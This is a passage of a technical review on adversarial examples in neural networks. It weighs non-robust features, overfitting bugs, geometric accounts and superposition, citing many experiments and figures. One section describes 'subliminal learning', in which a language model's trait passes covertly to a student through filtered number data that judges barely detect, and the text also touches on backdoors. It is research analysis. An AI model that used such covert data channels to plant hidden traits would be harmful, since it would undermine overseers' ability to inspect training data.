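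Goh called his number a weak lower bound, since a deep network could extract more from robust features than a linear classifier can. Strictly, it's a bound on the accuracy robust features could supply, because the network that scored 63.3% may have relied on other features. Either way, the random-label result alone is poor evidence for non-robust features. Goh found no leakage in the permuted set and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy there. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and said that worry about leakage was one of their main reasons for building that set.

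### Learning from another network's mistakes

A network trained on correct labels made the perturbations. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network's answers can pass on what it has learned even when all of them are wrong.

Wallace trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, for only two passes through the CIFAR-10 training pictures, and it reached 63.1% accuracy on the test set. He used it to relabel all 50,000 training pictures and threw away the ones it labeled correctly. This left 18,768 unaltered pictures, all with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

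Wallace then ran a similar experiment with images from an unrelated task. He used a network that classified MNIST digits with 99.1% accuracy to label the images in FashionMNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these images and labels classified digits with 91.0% accuracy, although its training data contained no images of digits. Training one network on another's outputs is called distillation, and Wallace argued that Ilyas and colleagues' experiment was a special case of it.

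Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network must have copied the first network's features rather than its weights, because the experiment works across architectures. This was their original hypothesis. If the first network's features were useless on ordinary pictures, the copied features would be too. They explained Wallace's results in the same way. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on this mistake will also associate green with frogs, which often gives the right label.

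The example also points to a difference between the two experiments. Wallace's networks could have succeeded using visible features alone, because green is easy to see and a dog that a half-trained network calls "cat" probably looks a bit like a cat. In the permuted set, visible features alone would have led to wrong answers.

Still, Wallace's point limits how the result can be described. In the clothing experiment, the information about digits came from the network that supplied the labels, not from the pictures of clothing. Similarly, the information about deer in an altered cat picture came from a network trained on pictures of deer. The experiment shows that this first network had learned patterns that predict the class of new pictures, but not that the altered picture resembles a deer in any other way.

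A more damaging version of the objection is that a new network might recover the first network's entire decision rule just by seeing enough examples of its behaviour. The new network would then inherit the first one's accuracy even if the adversarial changes were arbitrary quirks. Wallace illustrated this with 32 random points in a square, labelled at random so that there was no general rule to learn. A small network memorized all 32. He made an adversarial example from each point, gave it the opposite label and trained a new network on the results. The new network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly.

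Engstrom and colleagues doubted that this applies to large networks. About $d+1$ labelled points can determine a linear classifier with $d$ inputs, whatever the points are. Deep networks are far more flexible, and earlier researchers had failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise. Another critic's experiment provided a better reply. It produced adversarial examples that fooled the first network just as reliably, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing.

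### Adversarial examples that are just bugs

That critic, Nakkiran, observed that the usual search mixes two kinds of change. When an attack alters a picture of a dog so that a network labels it an airplane, for example, the gradient may make the picture a little bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. It may also change the picture in ways that affect only that one network. Nakkiran wanted only perturbations of the second kind.

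He trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights. Then he searched for changes that would fool the target network $f$ but leave the others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, giving the correct answer. For a picture $x$ with true class $y$, the search minimizes

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The resulting pictures fooled the target network about 99% of the time. The table gives the share that also produced the intended wrong answer in a newly trained network outside the group of ten. The last two columns give results for networks trained from scratch on a permuted-label set made with each method.

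| Perturbation | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, per-pixel limit | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, per-pixel limit | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, straight-line limit | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, straight-line limit | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on the non-transferring perturbations learned to classify cats as "deer", matching their training labels. This result weakens the strong version of the distillation objection, because the labels still matched the first network's predictions but the new networks didn't recover its decision rule.

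However, the second term in Nakkiran's formula rewards changes that make the other networks more confident in the true class. An altered cat labeled "deer" may therefore contain extra faint evidence for "cat", which would mislead a new network. This could partly explain why accuracy on the true labels fell below the 10% expected from guessing. Random labels avoid the problem because the extra evidence for the original class then has no connection with the label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* includes this version, and the new network scored 11.3%, about the same as guessing. These perturbations therefore seem to contain almost nothing about the target class that a new network can learn.

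Nakkiran also built a problem whose data have no non-robust features on any reasonable definition. Each picture is entirely white (every pixel near +1) or entirely black (near −1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on overall brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the training labels. Changing each pixel by 0.01, half a percent of the distance from black to white, could flip the network's answer on almost every test picture.

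Overfitting made the network non-robust. To match the wrong labels, the network had to distinguish each mislabelled white square from the other white squares, which differ only in their random noise. Its scores therefore had to change steeply over tiny distances. After a single pass through the data, before it had memorized the wrong labels, the network was still robust.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted both experiments and called the squares a neat demonstration that bugs can cause adversarial examples. They stood by their main claim that adversarial examples "will not just go away as we fix bugs", because some come from features that help with classification. They also added Nakkiran's perturbations to their comparison of architectures, which had linked transfer to how much a new network learns. The perturbations fit the existing trend, with very little transfer and very little learning.

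By this stage the two sides largely agreed on the facts. Standard attacks mostly find features, but, as Nakkiran wrote, "bugs are abundant as well". An adversarial example alone is therefore no evidence for the alien-concept reading, because it matters how someone found it.

### A geometric account of the same experiment

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, tried to explain the permuted-label result without using features. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, which they treat as a thin sheet. They argue that during training, the boundary between two classes first moves close to this sheet and then forms shallow dimples, passing just below the images of cats and just above the images of guacamole. An attack then only has to move a cat image a short way down from the sheet to cross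 the boundary.

Suppose the boundary lies a distance $\varepsilon$ below each cat and $\varepsilon$ above each guacamole. The attack moves every cat down by $2\varepsilon$ and relabels it "guacamole", and moves every guacamole up by $2\varepsilon$ and relabels it "cat". A new network trained on these pictures has to place its boundary above the moved cats and below the moved guacamoles. If it again leaves a gap of $\varepsilon$, the boundary ends up almost exactly where the first network had it, so the new network classifies the original cats correctly.

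Shamir and colleagues supported the picture by splitting real perturbations into a part along the sheet and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part looked like noise but caused nearly all of the change in the model's scores. The part along the sheet barely changed the scores but made visual sense. For instance, it began to open the loops of an "8", turning it into a "2".

Shamir and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, and associate the directions off the sheet with non-robust features. This is plausible, because a direction in which pictures hardly vary can still be informative about the class, as in Ilyas and colleagues' model with two Gaussian clouds. But if the side of the sheet that counts as "cat" is an accident of training, separately trained networks should often disagree about it, and adversarial examples shouldn't transfer. Shamir and colleagues list transfer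 as their main unsolved problem. Nakkiran's perturbations are also hard for their account to explain. They too push pictures across the first network's boundary and swap the labels, so the same reasoning seems to predict that a new network would recover the boundary, but it did not.

### How many adversarial examples use features

If both kinds exist, we would like to know how often an ordinary attack produces each. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates this by asking whether copies of the attacked network also respond to the change. The researchers trained four more networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights, and averaged their outputs. For each adversarial example $x'$ made from a picture $x$, they computed

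$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho}$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the averaged output, $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\rho$ is the average distance between ordinary pictures from the two classes. A score of 1 means the copies respond to the change as if the picture had been replaced with one from the other class. A score near 0 means they hardly respond, so the example exploits a weakness of the attacked network.

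The next table gives the percentage of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. The middle column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly.

| Limit per pixel | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | |
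| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | | 3.5% |

Against a standard network, the weakest attacks mostly find bugs, while attacks at the common limit of 8/255 almost never do. Apparently, manipulating a feature takes a larger change than exploiting a blind spot, but when the allowed change is large enough to manipulate a feature, the gradient tends to lead to one. An adversarially trained network shows the same pattern with larger perturbations.

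Sharpness-aware training suggests that bugs and easily manipulated features are separate weaknesses. It removed many of the bugs but did not make the features harder to manipulate. The average change needed to manipulate them was 0.38 in straight-line distance with or without it, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. The two kinds of example also respond differently to slight cropping, rotation, flipping or recolouring. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while examples built with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and the network usually went back to the right answer.

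However, the score measures agreement among near-identical networks trained on the same pictures, so it counts a mistake they all share as a feature. The percentages also depend on the chosen cutoff, and the researchers expect a continuous range between the two kinds. The table is good evidence that most successful attacks of ordinary size exploit something that the training data and the network design reliably produce. We still need the permuted-label experiment as evidence that what they exploit is informative about the class.

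### Other ways of training

The networks discussed so far all learned from labelled pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued that a real feature should also be useful to networks that learn in other ways. They tried three methods that need no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar internal activations to two cropped or recoloured versions of the same picture, and different activations to different pictures. In masked-image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to pictures.

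They built robust and non-robust training sets following Ilyas and colleagues' procedure and trained a network on each set with each method. To find out what each network had learned, they used the labels to train a linear classifier on its internal activations, then tested the classifier on natural pictures. Relative usefulness is the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method reached when trained on natural pictures. A feature's overall score is its lowest relative usefulness across the four methods, including ordinary supervised learning.

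On CIFAR-10, the worst score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. In supervised learning alone, by Ilyas and colleagues' original measure, the two are nearly equal, at 0.854 and 0.823. The gap in worst scores is wider on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Li and colleagues report 0.672 for robust features and 0.134 for non-robust ones, but the second number can't be right by their own definition. They list a score of 0.074 for non-robust features in contrastive learning, so the worst score can be no higher than that, which makes their case slightly stronger.

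Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training and contain little real information. They compared these features to backdoors, which are meaningless patterns that an attacker plants in training pictures so that a network will associate them with a class. The comparison fails in one important respect, because non-robust features help classify ordinary photographs, as the permuted-label experiment demonstrated on unaltered test pictures. A planted pattern doesn't help with such photographs because they don't contain it.

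Informative but very faint patterns would also produce low scores. A picture in the non-robust set might look like a truck but contain faint patterns of a frog. A network trained to fill in missing patches will do well by learning what trucks look like, and it gains almost nothing from representing a pattern that changes each pixel by a percent or so. Cropping and recolouring may destroy the pattern. Only training on the label "frog" strongly rewards a network for keeping it. So the scores depend on how easily each method picks up a feature, as well as on how well the feature predicts the class.

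Whether a network learns non-robust features depends on more than whether it has labels. Li and colleagues also made non-robust sets from self-supervised networks, starting from random noise. A contrastive network trained on the set made from another contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so networks can learn some faint patterns without labels. A supervised network trained on the same pictures reached only 18.7%, even with labels. Starting from noise puts every network at a disadvantage, and Ilyas and colleagues' own non-robust set gave 45.6% when built from noise, compared with 87.7% when built from pictures. But when Li and colleagues started from pictures, the contrastive network still reached 41.8%, compared with 22.2% for the supervised one.

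The results suggest that each training method has its own faint patterns, which overlap only modestly. Consistent with this, adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between training methods, even where the architecture was similar. The separation isn't complete, however. When Li and colleagues attacked a contrastive network through its own training objective, its accuracy as a classifier fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simpler attack that just pushed the network's activations away from their original values lowered it to 33.2%.

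This limits the alien-concept reading. The patterns predict the class of new pictures, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful feature requires. But not every capable learner would find them in photographs of cats. If a network has an alien concept of a cat, the concept comes partly from the photographs and partly from how the network was trained.

Li and colleagues also challenged the robust features. Using AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, they found that networks trained on a robust set with ordinary supervision kept 18.9% accuracy against changes of size 0.5 and 12.4% against changes of 4/255 per pixel. With the self-supervised methods, robustness almost disappeared, with accuracy as low as 0.23%. They concluded that vulnerability comes from the model as well as the data. Another possible cause is the non-robust features that *Adversarial Samples Are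 Not Created Equal* found remaining in robust sets.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* takes a position between the two camps. It argues that many non-robust features respond to the same underlying patterns as robust ones but are more fragile. A network might detect fur by a method that a small change can disrupt. On this view, an adversarial perturbation looks alien because it shows how to break the detector, even though the pattern being detected may be familiar. The paper also allows for another type of feature, which responds to predictive patterns that are artefacts of the dataset and have nothing to do with what people see.

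### Hidden signals and a shared starting point

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning" in language models, an effect that at first looks like the permuted-label experiment. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove anything that refers to the trait and train a "student" on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names owls far more often than it did before training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats this as one case of covert influence, in which neither a person nor a language model judging the data can find more than a slight trace of the trait.

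*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also describes a version with digits. The teacher is a small network with one output for each of the ten digits and some extra outputs that have no meaning. It learns to read MNIST digits in the usual way, without any training on the extra outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and learns only to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. It still learns to recognize digits, although it never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), three extra outputs and 60,000 noise images are enough for the experiment.

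Here a network learns about digits from noise, which contains no information about digits. This might seem to undermine everything Ilyas and colleagues inferred from what their new networks learned.

The explanation depends on the shared starting weights. Call them $\theta_0$, and suppose that training on digits moved the teacher a short way, to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. For small changes, the teacher's extra outputs on any input then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ lists how much each output changes with each weight. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent, its weights move in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. To compare this with the direction in which the teacher moved, we take the inner product of the two:

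$$\Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so a small step never takes the student away from the teacher's direction, and usually takes it closer. The inputs don't have to be digits. Noise works because the student already has the teacher's original weights, and the outputs only need to indicate how those weights changed. If the student starts from different weights, the calculation no longer applies. The same change $\Delta$ might do something very different, since corresponding weights don't play the same role in the two networks.

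Something similar seems to happen in language models' internal activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction to love an animal acts largely like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a closely aligned vector. Removing this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Different models represent the same animal by different directions. Adding a model's own vector for a trait made it better at predicting numbers it had written under that trait, but this worked much less reliably for numbers from another model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which the teacher scrambles its bias into the numbers almost as a random network would, and only a student with nearly the same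 internal structure can unscramble it.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) weakens the claim that a shared start is strictly necessary. Students were trained on numbers from teachers that differed from them in various ways, and a run counted as a clear success if the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model (a family of small open language models), 97% of runs succeeded, and the typical rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% succeeded, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. The effect also passed between two model families, Pythia and OLMo, in 14% of runs, with a typical rise of 2.5 points. Within the OLMo family,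 the typical rise fell less sharply, from 9.6 points for the same model to 2.5 for models with different starting weights and training text.

Some of the transfer may depend only on how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only those frequencies, 40–92% of the effect between copies of the same Pythia model remained. Any model could learn from these frequencies, although earlier experiments with larger models had found that shuffling the numbers, which keeps their frequencies the same, removed most of the effect. In another setup, where students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every possible next word, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. But those probabilities can include the names of animals, and when the researchers removed the names, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model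 to a larger one.

Researchers still dispute the mechanism behind subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular method for training large models that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Tang and colleagues obtained the effect while training all the weights of a small model, so it doesn't always require LoRA.

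### Transfer as a test of where a feature lies

Subliminal learning is a useful comparison because its signal is strong between copies of the same model and usually much weaker between models with different starting weights. Adversarial perturbations depend less on shared starting weights. The new networks in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments started from fresh random weights, and several had different architectures, but they still learned the true classes. In Nakkiran's tests, most ordinary adversarial examples also made a network with new starting weights give the intended wrong answer. A signal that only a near-copy of the first network could use would not have these effects. Separately trained networks can use what the perturbations contain, which is the best reason for saying that the feature lies in the data and not in one set of weights.

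Even so, transfer alone doesn't show that a feature is informative about the class. Tang and colleagues' number frequencies transfer between models, though they have no natural connection with owls or any other animal. The evidence that adversarial perturbations are informative is still the accuracy, on unaltered pictures, of networks trained on permuted labels.

Lack of transfer doesn't prove that an adversarial example is a bug, either. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) demonstrates this with two simple models that distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, one linear and one quadratic. The quadratic model can also multiply pixel values together. The researchers added an XOR artefact to the images, based on an "either but not both" rule that a linear model can't represent. Each model was vulnerable to different small perturbations, and fooling both at once meant combining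 the two. The artefact was a real regularity in the data, but changing it fooled only the quadratic model, which could learn it.

The paper left open whether any real dataset has this property. Li and colleagues' results may be an example, with training methods in place of the linear and quadratic models. If so, some perturbations that *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* would classify as features could look like bugs to someone who used a contrastive network for comparison.

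## Overlapping features inside the network as a rival explanation

The permuted-label experiment shows that adversarial changes carry information about the class, but it doesn't explain how hundreds of tiny changes add up to a high "deer" score inside the network. Researchers who study networks' internal activations have proposed that a network represents more features than it can keep separate, so the features overlap. On this account, an attacker can use the overlaps to activate a feature whose pattern is not in the picture.

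### How features interfere

A layer with $d$ units turns each picture into $d$ numbers, which we can treat as an arrow in $d$-dimensional space. Many researchers assume that each feature has its own direction $v_i$ in this space, and that the arrow is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength $a_i$ in the picture. If the directions have length 1, a later layer can read feature $j$ by measuring how far the arrow $h$ points along $v_j$:

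$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The second is interference, the sum of the other features' activations, each weighted by that feature's overlap with $v_j$. Two features at right angles have an overlap of zero.

A layer can keep all its features at right angles only if it has at least as many dimensions as features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of them must overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that this is common. For example, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers, so its class directions can't all be at right angles.

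Superposition causes little interference on ordinary pictures because most features are absent from most of them. Suppose 400 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, which is typical of random directions in 400 dimensions. An ordinary picture contains ten of them at strength 1. If the signs are random, their contributions mostly cancel, and the typical disturbance is $0.05\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.16. The network can usually suppress this by subtracting a constant such as 0.3 and setting negative results to zero.

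An attacker who changes all 400 features by 0.05, each in the direction that raises the "cat" reading, adds $400 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 1.0$ to that reading. This equals the activation from a real cat, so the network can't subtract it without also missing real cats. Yet the attack's straight-line size is only 1.0, compared with about 3.2 for the ten features already active in the picture.

Goodfellow and colleagues' sum over pixels works in much the same way, but here the possible interference also depends on how many features share the space. If $M$ features point in random directions in $d$ dimensions, an attack of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ can produce interference of about $\varepsilon\sqrt{M/d}$. Having ten times as many features in the same space makes the worst-case interference about three times as large. This estimate assumes the attacker can change each feature separately,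 which may not be possible by changing pixels. On the other hand, a real network has many layers, and false activations in one become inputs to the next.

### Small networks with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large network, so the clearest tests use small artificial networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained networks to compress 100 numbers, each representing one feature, into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks pack more features into the 20 units when features are rarely active, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition by changing how often features were active.

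They trained 30 networks this way and attacked each one with changes a tenth the size of an average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per hidden unit, and dipped only where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs, so that each feature overlapped with just one other.

They then reversed the experiment by training new networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At the same feature frequency, these networks represented fewer features per unit than standard ones. In one comparison, the average overlap in the standard network was about twice that in the robust one. In the first experiment, changing how often features appeared also changed the data, which could have affected vulnerability. In the second, adversarial training reduced superposition with the data held fixed. It also made the networks more robust than their amount of superposition would predict,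 so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as their number.

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the arrangement predicts the attack itself. In their task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore compute the true class after an attack, rather than assume that a small change leaves it alone. Their network compresses the input with a matrix $W_e$ and then reads each class $c$ along a direction $w_c$. The most efficient small change for raising class $k$ relative to class $j$ is

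$$\delta \propto W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)$$

An input number should therefore rise if its direction points more towards class $k$ than class $j$, and fall if it points more towards class $j$. The attack can also change the evidence for classes that seem irrelevant. Suppose a network has two hidden units and three classes, with class 1 along $(1,0)$ and class 2 along $(0,1)$. If class 3 points halfway between them, it overlaps equally with both, so an attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the evidence for class 3 unchanged. If class 3 instead points along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, it overlaps with class 1 by 0.71 and with class 2 by −0.71, so the same attack strongly reduces the evidence for class 3.

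Projected gradient descent found changes close to the formula's predictions, with a cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.97 for six classes in two hidden units and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 units. When the hidden layer had one unit per class, 1,000 attacks found no adversarial examples. With two hidden units, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

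The same experiments also suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When features appeared independently in the training data, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features appeared in fixed pairs, the arrangements were more alike, and 33% transferred. In a third dataset, where the classes formed a ring and neighbours often appeared together, the arrangements were nearly identical apart from rotation, and 98% transferred. Rotating all the directions in a network together doesn't change their overlaps, so it doesn't change the best attack either.

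On this account, Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations could exploit feature overlaps specific to one network, while ordinary attacks mostly use overlaps that the training data produce in every network.

### Image classifiers

The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Gorton and Lewis compared a standard ResNet-18 with adversarially trained versions, using sparse autoencoders to estimate superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a much longer list. More superposition should make the activations harder to reconstruct this way, and with the same number of features, the autoencoders reconstructed the adversarially trained networks' activations more accurately than the standard network's.

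Gorton and Lewis could not think of another explanation for this, but adversarial training might make the activations simpler, for instance by confining them to fewer dimensions. Simpler activations are easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap. Gorton and Lewis also had no way to change superposition directly in a ResNet-18, so they could test only one direction of cause and effect.

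They also found that adversarial pictures activate more features. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 for ordinary pictures to 351 after an attack with projected gradient descent. We would expect this if the attack slightly changes many features at once. But the autoencoder learned its features from ordinary pictures, and may use many of them to reconstruct any unfamiliar activation. A one-step attack raised the average only to 128.

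Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores in vision transformers and examined the side effects of each attack. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for example, also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score. The overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two units for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. A strong penalty on large weights had much the same effect as a narrow layer, because it confined the activations to a few dimensions.

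But predicting an attack's side effects is different from explaining why it succeeds. If overlap between the classes were the main weakness, a wider layer should make the network more robust. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with changes to each pixel limited to 2/255.

| Units for ten classes | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
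| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Accuracy under attack hardly changed. Among the pictures that each network originally classified correctly, the attack succeeded on about 80% with two units and 85% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that narrow layers don't create vulnerability merely by making networks less capable. The figures are also evidence that superposition among the classes isn't the main cause of vulnerability in these networks, although features in earlier layers may still overlap. Stevinson and colleagues themselves conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

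### Joining the two theories

Gorton and Lewis think superposition can also explain the permuted-label result. An attack that makes the network classify a cat as a "deer" slightly activates many features that overlap with "deer". If these features are themselves useful, a new network can learn from them.

They did not test this explanation, which also requires that the features overlapping with "deer" tend to appear in pictures of deer. Otherwise, learning them won't help the new network recognize a deer. But in Stevinson and colleagues' artificial networks, the features that overlapped were ones that rarely appeared together. Features that often appeared together ended up at right angles, since interference between them would do the most harm.

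The results from vision transformers fit the explanation better. Similar classes such as "cat" and "dog" had similar directions, and these patterns recurred in networks trained from different starting weights. Some of the interference towards "cat" may therefore come from features that cats and dogs share, which are weak but real evidence for a cat. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a network already trained on millions of other images, the pattern disappeared, and the class directions were spaced about evenly in an order that varied from run to run. Superposition on its own explains how an attack works inside a network, but explaining the permuted-label result also requires overlaps that reflect similarities in the data. This brings the account close to Ilyas and colleagues' theory of non-robust features.

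Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, links the two theories by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same space. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, but gave 30 of the 100 features 30 times the amplitude of the other 70. The 70 weak features stood in for non-robust ones. After adversarial training, the network dropped exactly those 70 at all four feature frequencies tested, while the standard network kept all 100 features at two of them.

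The set-up nearly guarantees this result. The attacker could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input size, and the strong features account for almost all of that size. By a rough calculation from the published settings, the attacker could change a weak feature by more than four times its largest possible value, so a network trained under such attacks gains nothing from representing such a feature. Also, the task was to reconstruct the input, so there were no labels for a non-robust feature to predict.

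An earlier experiment in the same paper may be more informative. All 100 features had the same amplitude and frequency, so none was inherently more fragile than the others. Adversarial training still made the network drop more of them than standard training did, and the dropped features tended to have less favourable overlaps with the rest. Fragility can therefore come from how a network represents a feature. Stevinson and colleagues make the same point, arguing that the same feature could be robust if it is represented at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and fragile if it overlaps with them.

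This fits the finding in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that robust and non-robust features are entangled and can respond to the same patterns. The researchers trained networks on Ilyas and colleagues' random-label and permuted-label datasets, then tested them on images rebuilt so that only an adversarially trained network's features still matched the class.

A network that had learned only unrelated quirks of the dataset should do no better than guessing on these pictures. On CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%, the random-label network scored 21–23%, but the permuted-label network, which controls for leakage from visible features, scored only 11–14%. The result was clearer on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing scores 11% and the permuted-label network scored 22–24%. Some of the accuracy above guessing could come from non-robust features that remained in the rebuilt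 pictures. The evidence for entanglement is suggestive and covers only part of what the networks learned.

The same paper found that slight adversarial training makes features more alike across networks. A standard network scored 58.3% on test pictures rebuilt from another standard network's features, but 79.9% when the features came from a slightly robust one. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class also transferred far better when made with a slightly robust network. If adversarial training first removes the overlaps specific to one network, an attack on what remains has to use patterns that other networks share.

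### Do neurons with one job rule out interference?

Much of the original case for superposition came from neurons (single units in a layer) that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread this evidence. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main role if we count positive and negative activations separately, and that about 7% more have two related roles.

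Cammarata's results on images bear more directly on adversarial examples. The classic examples came from InceptionV1, an early ImageNet classifier whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata improved the architecture while keeping the model's size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, with one "car" neuron in place of several for different kinds of car. They did not combine unrelated concepts, which superposition would predict they do. He calls all this a working hypothesis.

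In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a language model's output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

These findings weaken the view that networks bundle concepts arbitrarily. They count less against the readout formula, which concerns overlapping directions and can apply even if every neuron has a single function. In a transformer, neurons read from and write to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, which usually has fewer entries than a single layer has neurons. Two neurons with clear, separate functions can still write in overlapping directions. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

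Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe how the narrow stream creates connections between unrelated features, even with a perfect list of features. Some of these connections are large but have no effect on ordinary data, because the features they connect never appear together. The paper does not study attacks, but an attacker who can choose the input could activate such features together.

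The neuron studies also best describe strong activations on ordinary inputs, while the attacker in the 400-feature example uses weak ones. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a language model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Weak activations apparently matter little when they point in unrelated directions, as they do on ordinary text, but the experiment did not test what happens when an attacker lines them up. The share that can be removed also depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error and found that the largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5% of its neurons active.

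The autumn reports therefore don't rule out interference, but they change its likely cause. If Cammarata is right about image classifiers, their features overlap mainly because they detect similar things, and less because the network lacks space. That would make it easier to explain why adversarial changes carry real information about the class. It would also weaken Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples.

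### A combination that no photograph contains

The same arithmetic suggests that a search with no limit on the size of the change could easily produce a picture that looks like noise. Suppose half of the 400 features overlap positively with "cat". Turning those 200 fully on adds $200 \times 0.05 = 10$ to the "cat" reading, while a real cat adds 1. A search for the highest reading might also include a cat, but the cat would supply only one eleventh of the total. The rest would come from traces of 200 unrelated patterns mixed together. Networks with fewer overlapping features should give more recognizable results, as adversarially trained networks do.

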